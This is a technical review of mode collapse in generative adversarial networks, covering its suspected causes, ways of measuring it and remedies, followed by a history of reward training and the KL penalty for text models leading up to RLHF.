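Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, pointed out that the discriminator processes each image separately, so the gradient for one output does not depend on how similar the other outputs are to it. When the outputs are already close together, their gradients may all point the same way, and the outputs converge on whichever image the discriminator currently scores as most realistic. The discriminator then learns to reject that image, but identical outputs receive identical gradients, so they move away from it together. This matches the behaviour on the ring, where the generated points moved as a group.

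A discriminator that rates images one at a time can still respond to repetition. In the eight-mode example, D* falls to 1/9 at the overproduced mode because generated images are common there. However, the discriminator can learn this only after the generator has concentrated its output, and it then lowers the rating of every copy equally. Salimans and colleagues let the discriminator compare images within a batch. Goodfellow reported that this reduced collapse enough to make other defects more obvious, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts.

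### Forgetting earlier fakes

The cycle might end if the discriminator kept rejecting fakes from earlier rounds. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) reports a case in which it did not. On the paper's version of the ring, the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified points the generator had produced at iteration 3,000 as real, and the generator circled indefinitely.

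They then measured D's output along a random line through each real MNIST image. The output should peak at the real image, since moving away from it in either direction adds noise. In all ten runs, it instead fell steadily along the line at iteration 100,000 and rose steadily along the same line at 200,000. The problem was milder for a convolutional network trained on CelebA (celebrity photographs) but severe on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Thanh-Tung and Tran identified two causes. Each update uses only current fakes, and the features that separate these from real images may not help to recognise older fakes. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) independently conjectured that forgetting was a cause of the cycling.

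An earlier experiment by Metz and colleagues makes it unlikely that forgetting is the only cause. They trained the generator against a group of recent discriminators, which together should have retained some memory of earlier fakes. This did not visibly improve results on the ring, and using discriminators from more widely spaced points in training made training less stable. They suspected that each old discriminator was accurate only in the regions where it had trained, which left errors elsewhere for the generator to exploit. Forgetting also seems to be a better explanation for why the cycle continues than for why the generator concentrated its output in the first place.

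### A discriminator too small to notice missing images

Even a well-trained discriminator may be too small to detect that the generator's output is missing most of the data. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) showed that training can appear successful while the generator's distribution is still far from that of the data. If the discriminator has n adjustable weights, the objective can be within ε of its optimum even though the generator produces only about n log n/ε² different images.

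*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, outlines this kind of proof. For one fixed discriminator, the average score over m random images is close to the average over the whole distribution, and the probability of an error larger than ε shrinks exponentially with mε². A finite grid of discriminators can approximate every setting of the weights, and its size grows exponentially with n. With enough images, the error is small for every discriminator on the grid at once, and therefore for those in between. A generator that produced only those m images would then look nearly as varied as the full data to any discriminator of that size. The argument proves that such a generator exists, but not that training finds one.

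### Counting modes on stacked MNIST

Metz and colleagues built an image dataset with 1,000 known modes, one for each possible combination of three digits, by placing random MNIST digits in the red, green and blue channels of each image. They generated 25,600 images, used a trained classifier to identify the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. If a generator produced every combination equally often, the chance of a sample this large missing any particular one would be less than 1 in 100 billion.

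A standard GAN produced an average of 31 combinations when its discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half the generator's size. These counts overstate the variety because a single image is enough for a combination to count. Metz and colleagues also reported the KL divergence of the model from an even distribution, which equals log 1000 minus the model's entropy. The values were 5.99 and 2.58, which correspond to about 2.5 and 76 equally common combinations.

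Only the discriminator's size differed between these two models, so the result fits the theory that a small discriminator allows collapse. Larger networks covered all 1,000 combinations without a remedy for collapse, which contradicted *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*. Mode counts on stacked MNIST are therefore of little use for judging a training method unless the network sizes are the same.

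Counting modes can also miss collapse within a mode, even when the model produces every mode. Metz and colleagues trained GANs on digits with randomly chosen colours and compared the distribution of generated colours with that of the training data. Colour variety differed between models, but the difference was hardly visible in the samples.

### The birthday test

For ordinary photographs, there is no list of modes to check. In Arora and Zhang (2017), *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, the estimate of variety comes from how soon a generator repeats itself. The principle is the birthday paradox: in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely images, a batch of s contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N. The probability of at least one match is about

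1 − exp(−s²/2N)

A batch of s images drawn from N equally likely images has a 50% chance of containing a duplicate when N is about 0.72s², which Arora and Zhang rounded to s². Exact matches are too rare in practice to rely on, so a program selects the 20 most similar pairs in a batch and a person checks them for near-duplicates. Repeating this on new batches shows how large a batch must be to contain a duplicate at least half the time.

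When DCGAN, a widely used convolutional GAN, was trained on CelebA, the necessary batch size was about 400. This gives an estimate of 160,000 faces (or 115,000 without the rounding), fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in the training set. For ALI, a GAN with an added network that maps images back to z, the batch size was 1,000, which gives an estimate of one million. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested a stronger GAN one class at a time. Batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships required 500. The estimates therefore range from 2,500 to 250,000 images per class, compared with 6,000 real ones. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generators were not simply memorising.

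These estimates are rough. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a later version of the study raised the lower CelebA figure from 160,000 to 640,000, which is larger than the training set. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) replaced the human judge with a face-recognition network and estimated about 60,000 faces for its own GAN, three times the size of its training set. Arora and Zhang could not apply the test to variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older type of generator trained on an approximate likelihood, because the faces were too blurry to compare.

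*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem assumes equally likely outcomes. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and spreads the rest of its output over billions of others, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, and the test gives an estimate of only a few hundred distinct images. Arora and Zhang accept this because they consider such unevenness a failure too. The test is therefore a better measure of how concentrated the output is than of how many images the generator could produce.

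Arora and Zhang also used the test to check the theory about small discriminators. They trained DCGANs with eight discriminator sizes, keeping the other settings fixed. Estimated variety grew roughly in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. They called this a crude first test, but together with the stacked-MNIST results it is the most direct evidence that discriminator size affects collapse in practice.

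### Precision and recall

The Inception score, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, combines quality and variety in one number. It is high when a classifier confidently assigns each image to a class and the images cover many classes. A generator that produced only one perfect image for each of a classifier's ten classes would get the maximum score of 10, despite severe collapse within every class.

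*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argued that no single number can distinguish the ways a generator fails. Roughly, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the data, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generator. A generator that perfectly reproduces one of the eight clusters on the ring has 100% precision and 12.5% recall, while one that scatters points over the whole plane has full recall but almost no precision. Poor recall indicates mode collapse and poor precision indicates bad quality, according to *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019).

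With a finite sample, the boundary of each range has to be chosen. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) uses a 2019 refinement by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, which draws a ball around each point that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour (here k = 4) and takes the area covered by all the balls as the range. This ignores how often the generator produces points in each area. If it put 93% of its points in one cluster and 1% in each of the other seven, a large sample would still give nearly full recall.

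The 2018 definition is more informative because it produces a curve of precision against recall. Where precision equals recall, both equal the overlap between the distributions, Σ min(p_data, p_g), which is only 19.5% in this example. Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, found that later methods mainly measured the extremes of the curve, and showed how to recover the rest of the curve for most of these methods.

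The 2018 study also found that VAEs produced lower-quality samples than GANs but were less prone to mode collapse. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains why likelihood training preserves variety: a model that gives a training example zero probability incurs an infinite loss, so it can't drop a mode entirely. Base language models also learn by maximising likelihood, in their case the likelihood of the next token in real text.

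## Remedies for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks, 2016 to 2025

Researchers designed remedies for most of the suspected causes of mode collapse. Some show the discriminator several images together so that it can detect repetition. Some account for the discriminator's next updates when adjusting the generator, and others change the distance that the generator minimises. Others add the generator's entropy to the objective, like an entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, although a GAN's entropy is much harder to compute than a policy's.

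### Showing the discriminator several images

Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination, which gives the discriminator a measure of how close each image is to the rest of its batch. A discriminator layer turns every image into several short vectors. For each vector, it measures the distance d to the matching vector of every image in the batch, converts that distance to a closeness exp(−d), and adds up the results. Each total is 64 in a batch of 64 identical images, but about 1 if the images all differ greatly, because each image is then close only to itself. The discriminator still rates images individually, but the totals help it recognise a batch of near-copies.

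Packing is simpler because it only requires enlarging the discriminator's input layer. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) feeds a pack of m images, either all real or all generated, to the discriminator, which outputs one rating for the whole pack.

A discriminator that judges images in packs, each all real or all generated, detects missing modes more easily than uneven ones. Suppose the data has ten equally common modes. One generator never produces two of them but covers the other eight evenly. Another produces all ten, but makes five too often (14% each) and five too rarely (6% each). If half the images are real, the best possible discriminator that sees one image at a time is right 60% of the time against either generator. With packs of four, it is right 80% of the time against the generator with missing modes and 67% against the uneven one. Lin and colleagues used this property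 to show that packing penalises severe mode collapse.

Lin and colleagues tested minibatch discrimination and packing on a ring of eight clusters. A standard GAN covered 6.3 clusters on average, minibatch discrimination 4.3 and packing in pairs 7.9. On a grid of 25 clusters, the standard GAN covered 17.3 and the other two methods both covered 23.8. They concluded that minibatch discrimination is sensitive to the experimental settings. They also ran the birthday test on batches of 1,024 generated faces. Depending on the discriminator's size, between 42% and 100% of DCGAN's batches contained near-duplicates, compared with 0% to 33% when they packed images in pairs.

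Packing adds some weights to the discriminator, and the extra weights alone could help. In a test of this on the grid, changing the number of weights about tenfold had little measured effect, although the errors were large. This differs from earlier results on stacked MNIST, where a larger discriminator helped considerably.

### Anticipating the discriminator's response

Unrolling addresses the generator's tendency to shift its output toward whichever image the discriminator currently rates highest. Before each generator update, the training program simulates K future updates of the discriminator, then computes the generator's gradient through all of them. This gradient accounts for how new images would affect the discriminator's ratings, both directly and by changing the discriminator itself. Standard training accounts only for the direct effect. According to Metz and colleagues, so does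 the simpler method of training the discriminator for K steps before each generator update.

A game in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it shows why this helps. Suppose the first player anticipates one step of size η by the second, which will move y to y + ηx. The anticipated product is xy + ηx², and its gradient with respect to x is y + 2ηx. The extra 2ηx pulls x towards zero. With simultaneous steps, the pair spirals inward instead of outward, and its squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by about 1 − η² per step on average.

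On stacked MNIST, ten unrolling steps raised the number of digit combinations generated from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half the size. Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, which would explain why small discriminators benefit most.

They also trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps, and searched for the z that best reproduced each training image. The GANs with 10 steps came closest for 61% of the images, and the standard GANs, with 0 steps, for less than 1%. The samples showed no obvious difference in visual quality. The main drawback is that computation per training step grows linearly with the number of unrolling steps.

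Historical averaging is another way to stop the two networks from circling, and it takes less computation than unrolling. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes it as a penalty on the distance between a network's current weights and their average over past training, which discourages rapid changes. Metz and colleagues found that unrolling worked better on data drawn from a ring of Gaussians.

### Changing the distance

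Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou introduced in 2017, replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When two distributions don't overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is fixed at log 2, so it provides no gradient for training the generator. Even then, the Wasserstein distance shrinks as the distributions get closer. On the ring of radius 2, it is about 2.51 for a generator that produces only one of the eight clusters and 0.36 for a generator that misses only one.

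In a WGAN, the discriminator gives each image an unrestricted score instead of a probability. It maximises the difference between the average scores of real and generated images, subject to a limit on how quickly the score can change between similar images. A common version, WGAN-GP, enforces this limit by penalising slopes far from one.

The Wasserstein distance does not eliminate mode collapse. When Lin and colleagues trained a small network with the WGAN-GP loss on stacked MNIST, it produced 314 of the 1,000 digit combinations. The count rose to 966 when the discriminator rated images together in packs of four.

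### Why a GAN's entropy is hard to compute

A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so the entropy at each position can be calculated exactly as a sum. The entropy over whole answers must be estimated from samples, which is straightforward because the model gives the probability of each answer it samples.

A GAN generator outputs an image without its probability. DCGAN, for example, can turn 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values. The images therefore lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space. This surface has no volume in that space, so the images have no probability density there and the usual entropy formula doesn't apply. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) concludes that researchers cannot maximise a GAN's entropy directly. They can instead maximise a substitute or change the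 generator so that its entropy is defined.

### Substitutes for entropy

The pulling-away term, from *Energy-based Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), penalises similarity within a batch of generated images. In this kind of GAN, the discriminator assigns each image an energy, which should be low for real images and high for generated ones. As *Energy-Based Sequence GANs for Recommendation and Their Connection to Imitation Learning* (2017) points out, a generator that only minimised this energy would collapse to the single item with the lowest value. If S₁ to S_N are the discriminator's internal vectors for a batch of N images, the pulling-away term is the average squared cosine over all pairs:

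PT = (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} (cos(S_i, S_j))²

The term is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are all at right angles to each other. The generator minimises it along with the energy, which directly pushes images apart. Some later rewards for language models also compare the answers within a group.

The term responds most strongly to severe collapse. If a generator produces k unrelated images equally often, the term's average value is about 1/k. Going from one image to two lowers it by 0.5, but going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.001. Entropy, which is log k here, rises by 0.69 in both cases.

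Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) used a closer substitute in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*. Their generator minimises the average energy of its images minus its entropy. This is the same as maximising reward plus an entropy bonus, with negative energy as the reward and α = 1, so the ideal generator produces each image with probability proportional to exp(−energy).

They estimated the entropy through mutual information, which measures how much an image reveals about the z that produced it. Mutual information equals the entropy of the images minus the entropy that remains once z is known. Since z fully determines the image, the remaining entropy is zero and the mutual information equals the entropy of the images. An additional network learns to distinguish true pairs of z and G(z) from mismatched ones. If many values of z lead to the same image, the pairs become harder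 to distinguish and the estimate falls. *GANs with Variational Entropy Regularizers* (2020) also uses mutual information to avoid computing entropy.

This argument is exact only for discrete outputs. With continuous images, mutual information is infinite whenever every z gives a different image, even if all the images look alike. Kumar and colleagues maximised a related, bounded quantity because it worked better in practice. Even so, a generator could in principle score well on this quantity by encoding z in differences too small to see.

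Their generator nevertheless produced all 1,000 digit combinations on stacked MNIST, while WGAN-GP produced 959. With a fourth digit added, it produced all 10,000 combinations, while WGAN-GP produced 9,538. On CIFAR-10, however, its Fréchet Inception distance (FID) was worse than WGAN-GP's, at 35.0 against 31.0. FID compares the mean and covariance of a classifier's features for real and generated images, and lower is better.

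### Adding noise so that entropy exists

Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave the generator a well-defined entropy by adding random noise to every pixel value. The network computes an average image μ(z), and the output is

x = μ(z) + σ·ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and training adjusts its scale, σ. Every possible image now has a positive density, so the generator can minimise the usual GAN loss minus λH, where H is its entropy and λ sets the strength of the bonus.

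Computing H would still require an integral over all values of z, but training needs only the gradient of H. That gradient depends on the gradient of log p(x), which equals the average of (μ(z′) − x)/σ² over the values z′ that could have produced x. The algorithm estimates this average by sampling a few values of z′, starting from the z that did produce x. The entropy term then moves the image away from the average of μ(z′), towards less crowded regions.

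Entropy can also rise without the generator producing new kinds of images. Doubling a small σ across all 12,288 values adds more than 8,000 to the entropy, while covering 1,000 equally common modes instead of one adds only 6.9. Dieng and colleagues kept σ within fixed limits for other reasons. They added the same noise to the real images, so a large σ would have prevented the discriminator from telling real images from generated ones. A very small σ would have made the entropy gradient overwhelm the discriminator's signal.

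An experiment on stacked MNIST varied only λ, the weight on the entropy bonus, so it gives unusually direct evidence about the effect of entropy. Without the bonus, the GAN produced 418 digit combinations. With λ at one millionth it produced 990, and at 0.01 it produced 999.6 on average over five runs. At λ = 0.5 the count fell to 907, because the bonus began to outweigh the fit to the data.

Stacked MNIST is a favourable test for an entropy bonus because its modes are equally common. If two modes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, even an ideal GAN gives the rarer one 10.4% at λ = 0.01 and 27% at λ = 0.5. Dieng and colleagues also tested uneven data by keeping only five training images of some digits and 5,000 of the others. Their method still produced all ten digits, while DCGAN and packing lost more digits as the imbalance grew. Image scores also improved, with FID on CelebA falling from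 39.0 for DCGAN to 29.1 for their method.

### Comparing results on stacked MNIST

The table shows how many of the 1,000 combinations each method produced, alongside a baseline from the same study.

| Remedy | Study and network | Baseline | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, ten steps | Metz and colleagues, small discriminator | 31 | 327 |
| Minibatch discrimination | Lin and colleagues, small discriminator | 79 | 264 |
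| Packs of four | Lin and colleagues, small discriminator | 79 | 667 |
| Minibatch discrimination | Lin and colleagues, DCGAN | 79 | 25 |
| Packs of two | Lin and colleagues, DCGAN | 79 | 1,000 |
| Maximum-entropy generator | Kumar and colleagues | 959 (WGAN-GP) | 1,000 |
| Noise and entropy bonus | Dieng and colleagues, DCGAN | 418 (λ = 0) | 999.6 |

The counts don't rank the methods reliably, because networks and training differ between studies. DCGAN produced 79 combinations in Lin's experiments and 392 in Dieng's. Lin and colleagues used the same small networks as Metz and colleagues but trained them five times as long, so the table overstates the advantage of packing over unrolling. Comparisons within a single study may also be unequal. In the DCGAN test, minibatch discrimination required 48 million discriminator weights, while packing required 4.3 million. When the discriminator was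 half the generator's size, the two methods performed almost equally, with 837 combinations for minibatch discrimination and 841 for packs of two.

The accompanying KL divergences are not all comparable either. The reverse divergence from an even distribution over 1,000 modes cannot exceed log 1000, or 6.9, but Dieng and colleagues report 8.0 for DCGAN. This suggests they measured the forward divergence, which has no such limit.

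### Giving up variety for quality

Less variety can make images look better. Metz and colleagues noted that when a generator drops rare modes, it can devote more of its capacity to the common ones, and its samples look more typical. The truncation trick deliberately trades variety for image quality. It became widely known through BigGAN, a large image generator presented in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018).

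During training, each number in z comes from a standard bell curve. When generating images, the sampler excludes any number further from zero than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, the standard deviation of each number falls from 1 to 0.54, and with a threshold of 0.5 it falls to 0.28. The inputs are therefore closer to the centre of the range on which the generator trained, which improves individual images but reduces their variety. With a threshold near zero, every z is almost the same, so the generator would produce nearly the same image each time for a given class.

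Truncation, like temperature in a language model, leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the threshold restores the original variety. Truncation doesn't work with every network. *Generative Adversarial Networks* notes that truncating z makes some large models produce saturated colours. Brock and colleagues found that they could prepare a generator for truncation with orthogonal regularisation, an extra penalty on its weights during training.

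### A simpler GAN in 2025, and diffusion models

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that a better loss could replace many of the special techniques that GANs had accumulated. Under the classic loss, the discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, and a single boundary may be enough. The generator can then move all its images just across that boundary and ignore most of the data. The alternative, a "relativistic" loss from 2018, compares each generated image with a real one. If higher scores mean more realistic images, the discriminator minimises the average of

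log(1 + exp(D(G(z)) − D(x)))

Earlier theoretical work had shown that the relativistic loss has no local minima at which the generator drops modes, whereas the classic loss has many. But Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the relativistic loss does not always converge, so they added two penalties on the squared slope of the discriminator's score, one at real images and one at generated images. When the generator matches the data, the slope should be zero so that the discriminator does not push the generator away from that match. The WGAN-GP penalty instead encourages a slope of one, which can prevent training from converging.

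With both penalties, a small network trained on stacked MNIST produced all 1,000 digit combinations under the relativistic loss and 693 under the classic loss. The KL divergences were 0.08 and 0.93, equivalent to about 925 and 396 equally common combinations. With a penalty only at real images, training diverged under either loss. The comparison is controlled but covers only one artificial dataset. The proof of convergence applies only when training starts close to the solution.

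The full model, R3GAN, also produced all 1,000 combinations. It did not use minibatch standard deviation, a technique that gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. Mode collapse can therefore be avoided even when the discriminator rates images one at a time.

By then, diffusion models had made the problem less pressing. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to real images during training. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Every training image contributes to the loss, so ignoring a mode raises the loss, much as it does in likelihood training. Researchers who wanted varied images could therefore switch to diffusion models instead of repairing a GAN. Diffusion models are slower, however, because they typically run their network tens or hundreds of times per image, while a GAN runs its generator once.

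By 2025, the gap in variety between GANs and diffusion models was small on the datasets that Huang and colleagues tested. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for a version of BigGAN. On 32-by-32 images, its recall was 0.63, comparable to a diffusion model's. Recall ignores how often a model produces each kind of image, so models with similar recall could still produce them in different proportions. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet images or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

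## Text models trained on rewards and the arrival of the KL penalty, 2015 to 2022

Researchers began training text generators on rewards because maximum-likelihood training has two weaknesses. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) traces this argument to a 2015 paper by Ranzato and colleagues. A likelihood-trained model learns to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own, so one early mistake can lead to more. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Likelihood also scores one word at a time, whereas readers judge whole texts. A reward can address both weaknesses by scoring the model's own complete texts. But training on rewards can also make those texts less varied, a problem already known from reinforcement learning and GANs.

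### Adversarial training for text

An image discriminator's gradient indicates how to change each pixel slightly. This doesn't work for text, because a slight change to one word rarely yields another word. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided the problem by treating the generator as a policy whose reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the finished text is real. The discriminator can only score complete texts, so the training program completes each partial text several times at random and averages the scores to estimate a reward for every token. The generator first trains by maximum likelihood, then alternates training with the discriminator.

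To test the method on data with a known distribution, Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network, the "oracle", to generate 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens. They scored each generator by the average negative log-probability that the oracle assigned to the generator's output, so lower scores were better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, maximum likelihood 9.04 and random tokens 10.31. They also asked 70 experts to judge Chinese poems, and the experts judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be written by humans, compared with 42% of the likelihood model's and 60% of the real ones.

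The oracle score does not account for variety. For a generator q and an oracle p, it equals D(q‖p) + H(q), so if two generators are equally far from the oracle in reverse KL, the one with lower entropy gets the better (lower) score. A generator that always produced the oracle's most probable sequence would get the best possible score.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent collapse by adding the entropy of the generator's whole output to its reward, with a coefficient of 1. They also replaced the discriminator with a network that learns a reward for every token. They measured variety with BLEU, which scores a text by the n-grams it shares with reference texts. They scored real image captions using generated captions as the references, so a generator that missed many kinds of caption did badly. With n-grams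 of up to two words, their method scored 0.87, the same as real captions, while maximum likelihood scored 0.80 and SeqGAN 0.68.

Shi and colleagues suggested that the entropy term might explain this variety. But their comparison can't separate the effect of the entropy term from that of the new reward, because the rival methods had neither.

### Comparing models over a range of temperatures

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that lowering the temperature of an ordinary likelihood model was enough to beat the GANs on the oracle test, where lower scores are better. At a temperature of 0.4, the model scored 5.50, while the best GAN-style method in the comparison, Shi's, scored 6.91. The model also beat the oracle's own sequences, which score 5.75 according to Shi and colleagues, because it avoided sequences that the oracle produces only occasionally.

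If one model has better quality and another has more variety, comparing them at a single temperature can't settle which is better. Caccia and colleagues therefore sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted a curve of its quality against its variety. One model is clearly better if it has higher quality at every level of variety.

They built their own text GAN from published improvements, including Williams and Peng's entropy bonus, and tried 300 configurations. They gave the likelihood model only a sixth as many trials, but it still beat the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety they compared, on both synthetic data and news sentences. At a temperature of 0.8, for example, its news sentences shared more n-grams of up to five words with real news than sentences from LeakGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, did (BLEU of 0.32 against 0.27), and fewer with one another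 (0.41 against 0.51).

The GAN's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs had the smallest learning rates and a lot of likelihood training beforehand, which suggests that they did well by staying close to the likelihood model. In a test with 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, models trained at higher temperatures adapted to them and produced less varied text when the temperature returned to normal. The LeakGAN paper had recommended raising the temperature during training to increase variety.

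The gap later narrowed. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same temperature comparison and found that its GAN scored slightly better than maximum likelihood on one measure of combined quality and variety, but the likelihood model's samples appeared more diverse on another measure.

### Whether rewards only sharpen a translation model

Reinforcement learning might improve a translation system merely by making its most likely words even more likely. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) called this the peakiness effect in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. A pretrained translator gives most of its probability to a few tokens, and training draws only a few samples at a time, so it rarely tries other tokens. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every sampled token gains probability, even when a less likely token would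 be better.

They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most probable, and 0 for the rest. After 100,000 updates, the correct token had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million updates. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the policy almost always chose the same token, often the wrong one.

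The team then trained a real German–English system with BLEU as the reward. Average next-token entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, BLEU still rose to 30.72. A constant reward contains no information about quality, so this result suggested that sharpening could account for almost the whole gain. The cause resembles the random drift in Williams's two-action learner.

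Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the reward matters when the model has something left to learn. They repeated the experiment on the data their model had already trained on, where the gains were at most about half a BLEU point. They then took a model trained on one kind of text and used rewards to adapt it to another:

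| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU | Rise in probability of the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 20.35 | 115% |
| Policy gradient, BLEU reward | 22.62 | 89% |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 24.53 | 95% |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 27.08 | 104% |

Minimum risk training compares several translations of the same sentence. Like a baseline, this lets the model move away from poor samples as well as towards good ones. The constant reward sharpened the model most but did not improve its translations, so sharpening can't explain these gains. Every version of reward training sharpened the model, including those that improved its translations, so Choshen and colleagues seem to have been right about this side effect but too pessimistic about what a model can learn from rewards.

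Higher rewards did not always mean better text either. The 2019 translation survey notes a case in which BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not appear in human evaluation.

### KL control for melodies and molecules

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, kept a frozen copy of the likelihood-trained model and penalised the new policy for moving away from it. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. With π for the trained policy, p for the frozen model and c for a constant, the objective is

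E[r]/c − D(π‖p)

Multiplying by c gives the form used in RLHF, with β = c. Hand-written rewards are rarely complete, so Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the model had learned from data. They also wanted its output to stay diverse.

"Sequence Tutor" (Jaques et al., 2017) first trained a network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for following rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note excessively. A KL penalty discouraged it from departing from the original network. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners significantly preferred the new melodies to those of the original network. Without the penalty, the network learned the rules but lost what it had learned from the songs. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible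 actions.

A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, used an incomplete reward that the model could exploit by repeating the single character N or producing long chains of carbon atoms. The team therefore added penalties for very short strings and long carbon chains. The final model produced more valid molecules than the original (36% against 30%), but they were simpler, and their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

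### An entropy bonus plus a pull towards likely text

The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus. Writing out the divergence of a policy π from a reference model π_ref gives

−β·D(π‖π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) log π(y) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)
= βH(π) + β·E[log π_ref(y)]

where y is a whole answer and the average is over answers from π. The first term is an entropy bonus with α = β. The second rewards text that the reference model considers likely. If the reference gave every possible answer the same probability, the second term would be constant and the penalty would act as a plain entropy bonus.

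The entropy term alone would favour completely random text, and the likelihood term alone would favour always giving the reference model's most probable answer. Their sum is largest when π = π_ref, where the penalty is zero. The likelihood term can also favour simple outputs. Jaques and colleagues attributed the simpler molecules their model generated partly to carbon's high probability under the original model.

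The reference model also helps with large vocabularies. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, an entropy bonus at α = 0.1 left the only rewarded token with a probability of 18%. If a reference model gives that token 10%, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives it 99.96%. The bonus raises the probability of every bad token equally, while the penalty keeps most of them improbable because they have little probability under the reference.

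The music experiments tested *Sequence Tutor* with and without the entropy term. The version without it added only log p to the reward, which makes the optimal policy deterministic, but Jaques and colleagues still sampled from it by turning its estimated values into probabilities. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those of the best version with the full KL penalty. This suggests that the entropy term wasn't necessary for pleasant melodies. Whether it made them more varied is unknown, because the evaluation did not measure how much the melodies differed from each other.

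### Why RLHF adopted the penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) tested an entropy bonus without the KL penalty's pull towards likely text. The team trained a language model to continue passages of fiction with positive sentiment, using an automatic classifier in place of human judges. Without a KL penalty, the model produced gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". It still did so when the team added an entropy bonus that targeted 30 nats (units of entropy in natural logarithms), equivalent to about ten trillion equally likely continuations. Both versions of the model scored about +8.0 with the classifier, so neither the reward nor the entropy revealed the failure.

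Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the penalty in their main experiments. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy close to the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores are valid. In tasks where people judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and relevant to the prompt.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. The paper gives the KL penalty two purposes: to encourage exploration and deter collapse to a single mode, and to keep summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

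*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended RLHF to a broad range of written instructions, producing InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. The penalty's stated purpose was to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy produces answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't prefer. A single penalty coefficient therefore had to work both for limiting the effect of reward model errors and for preserving variety.

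### The distribution that the objective asks for

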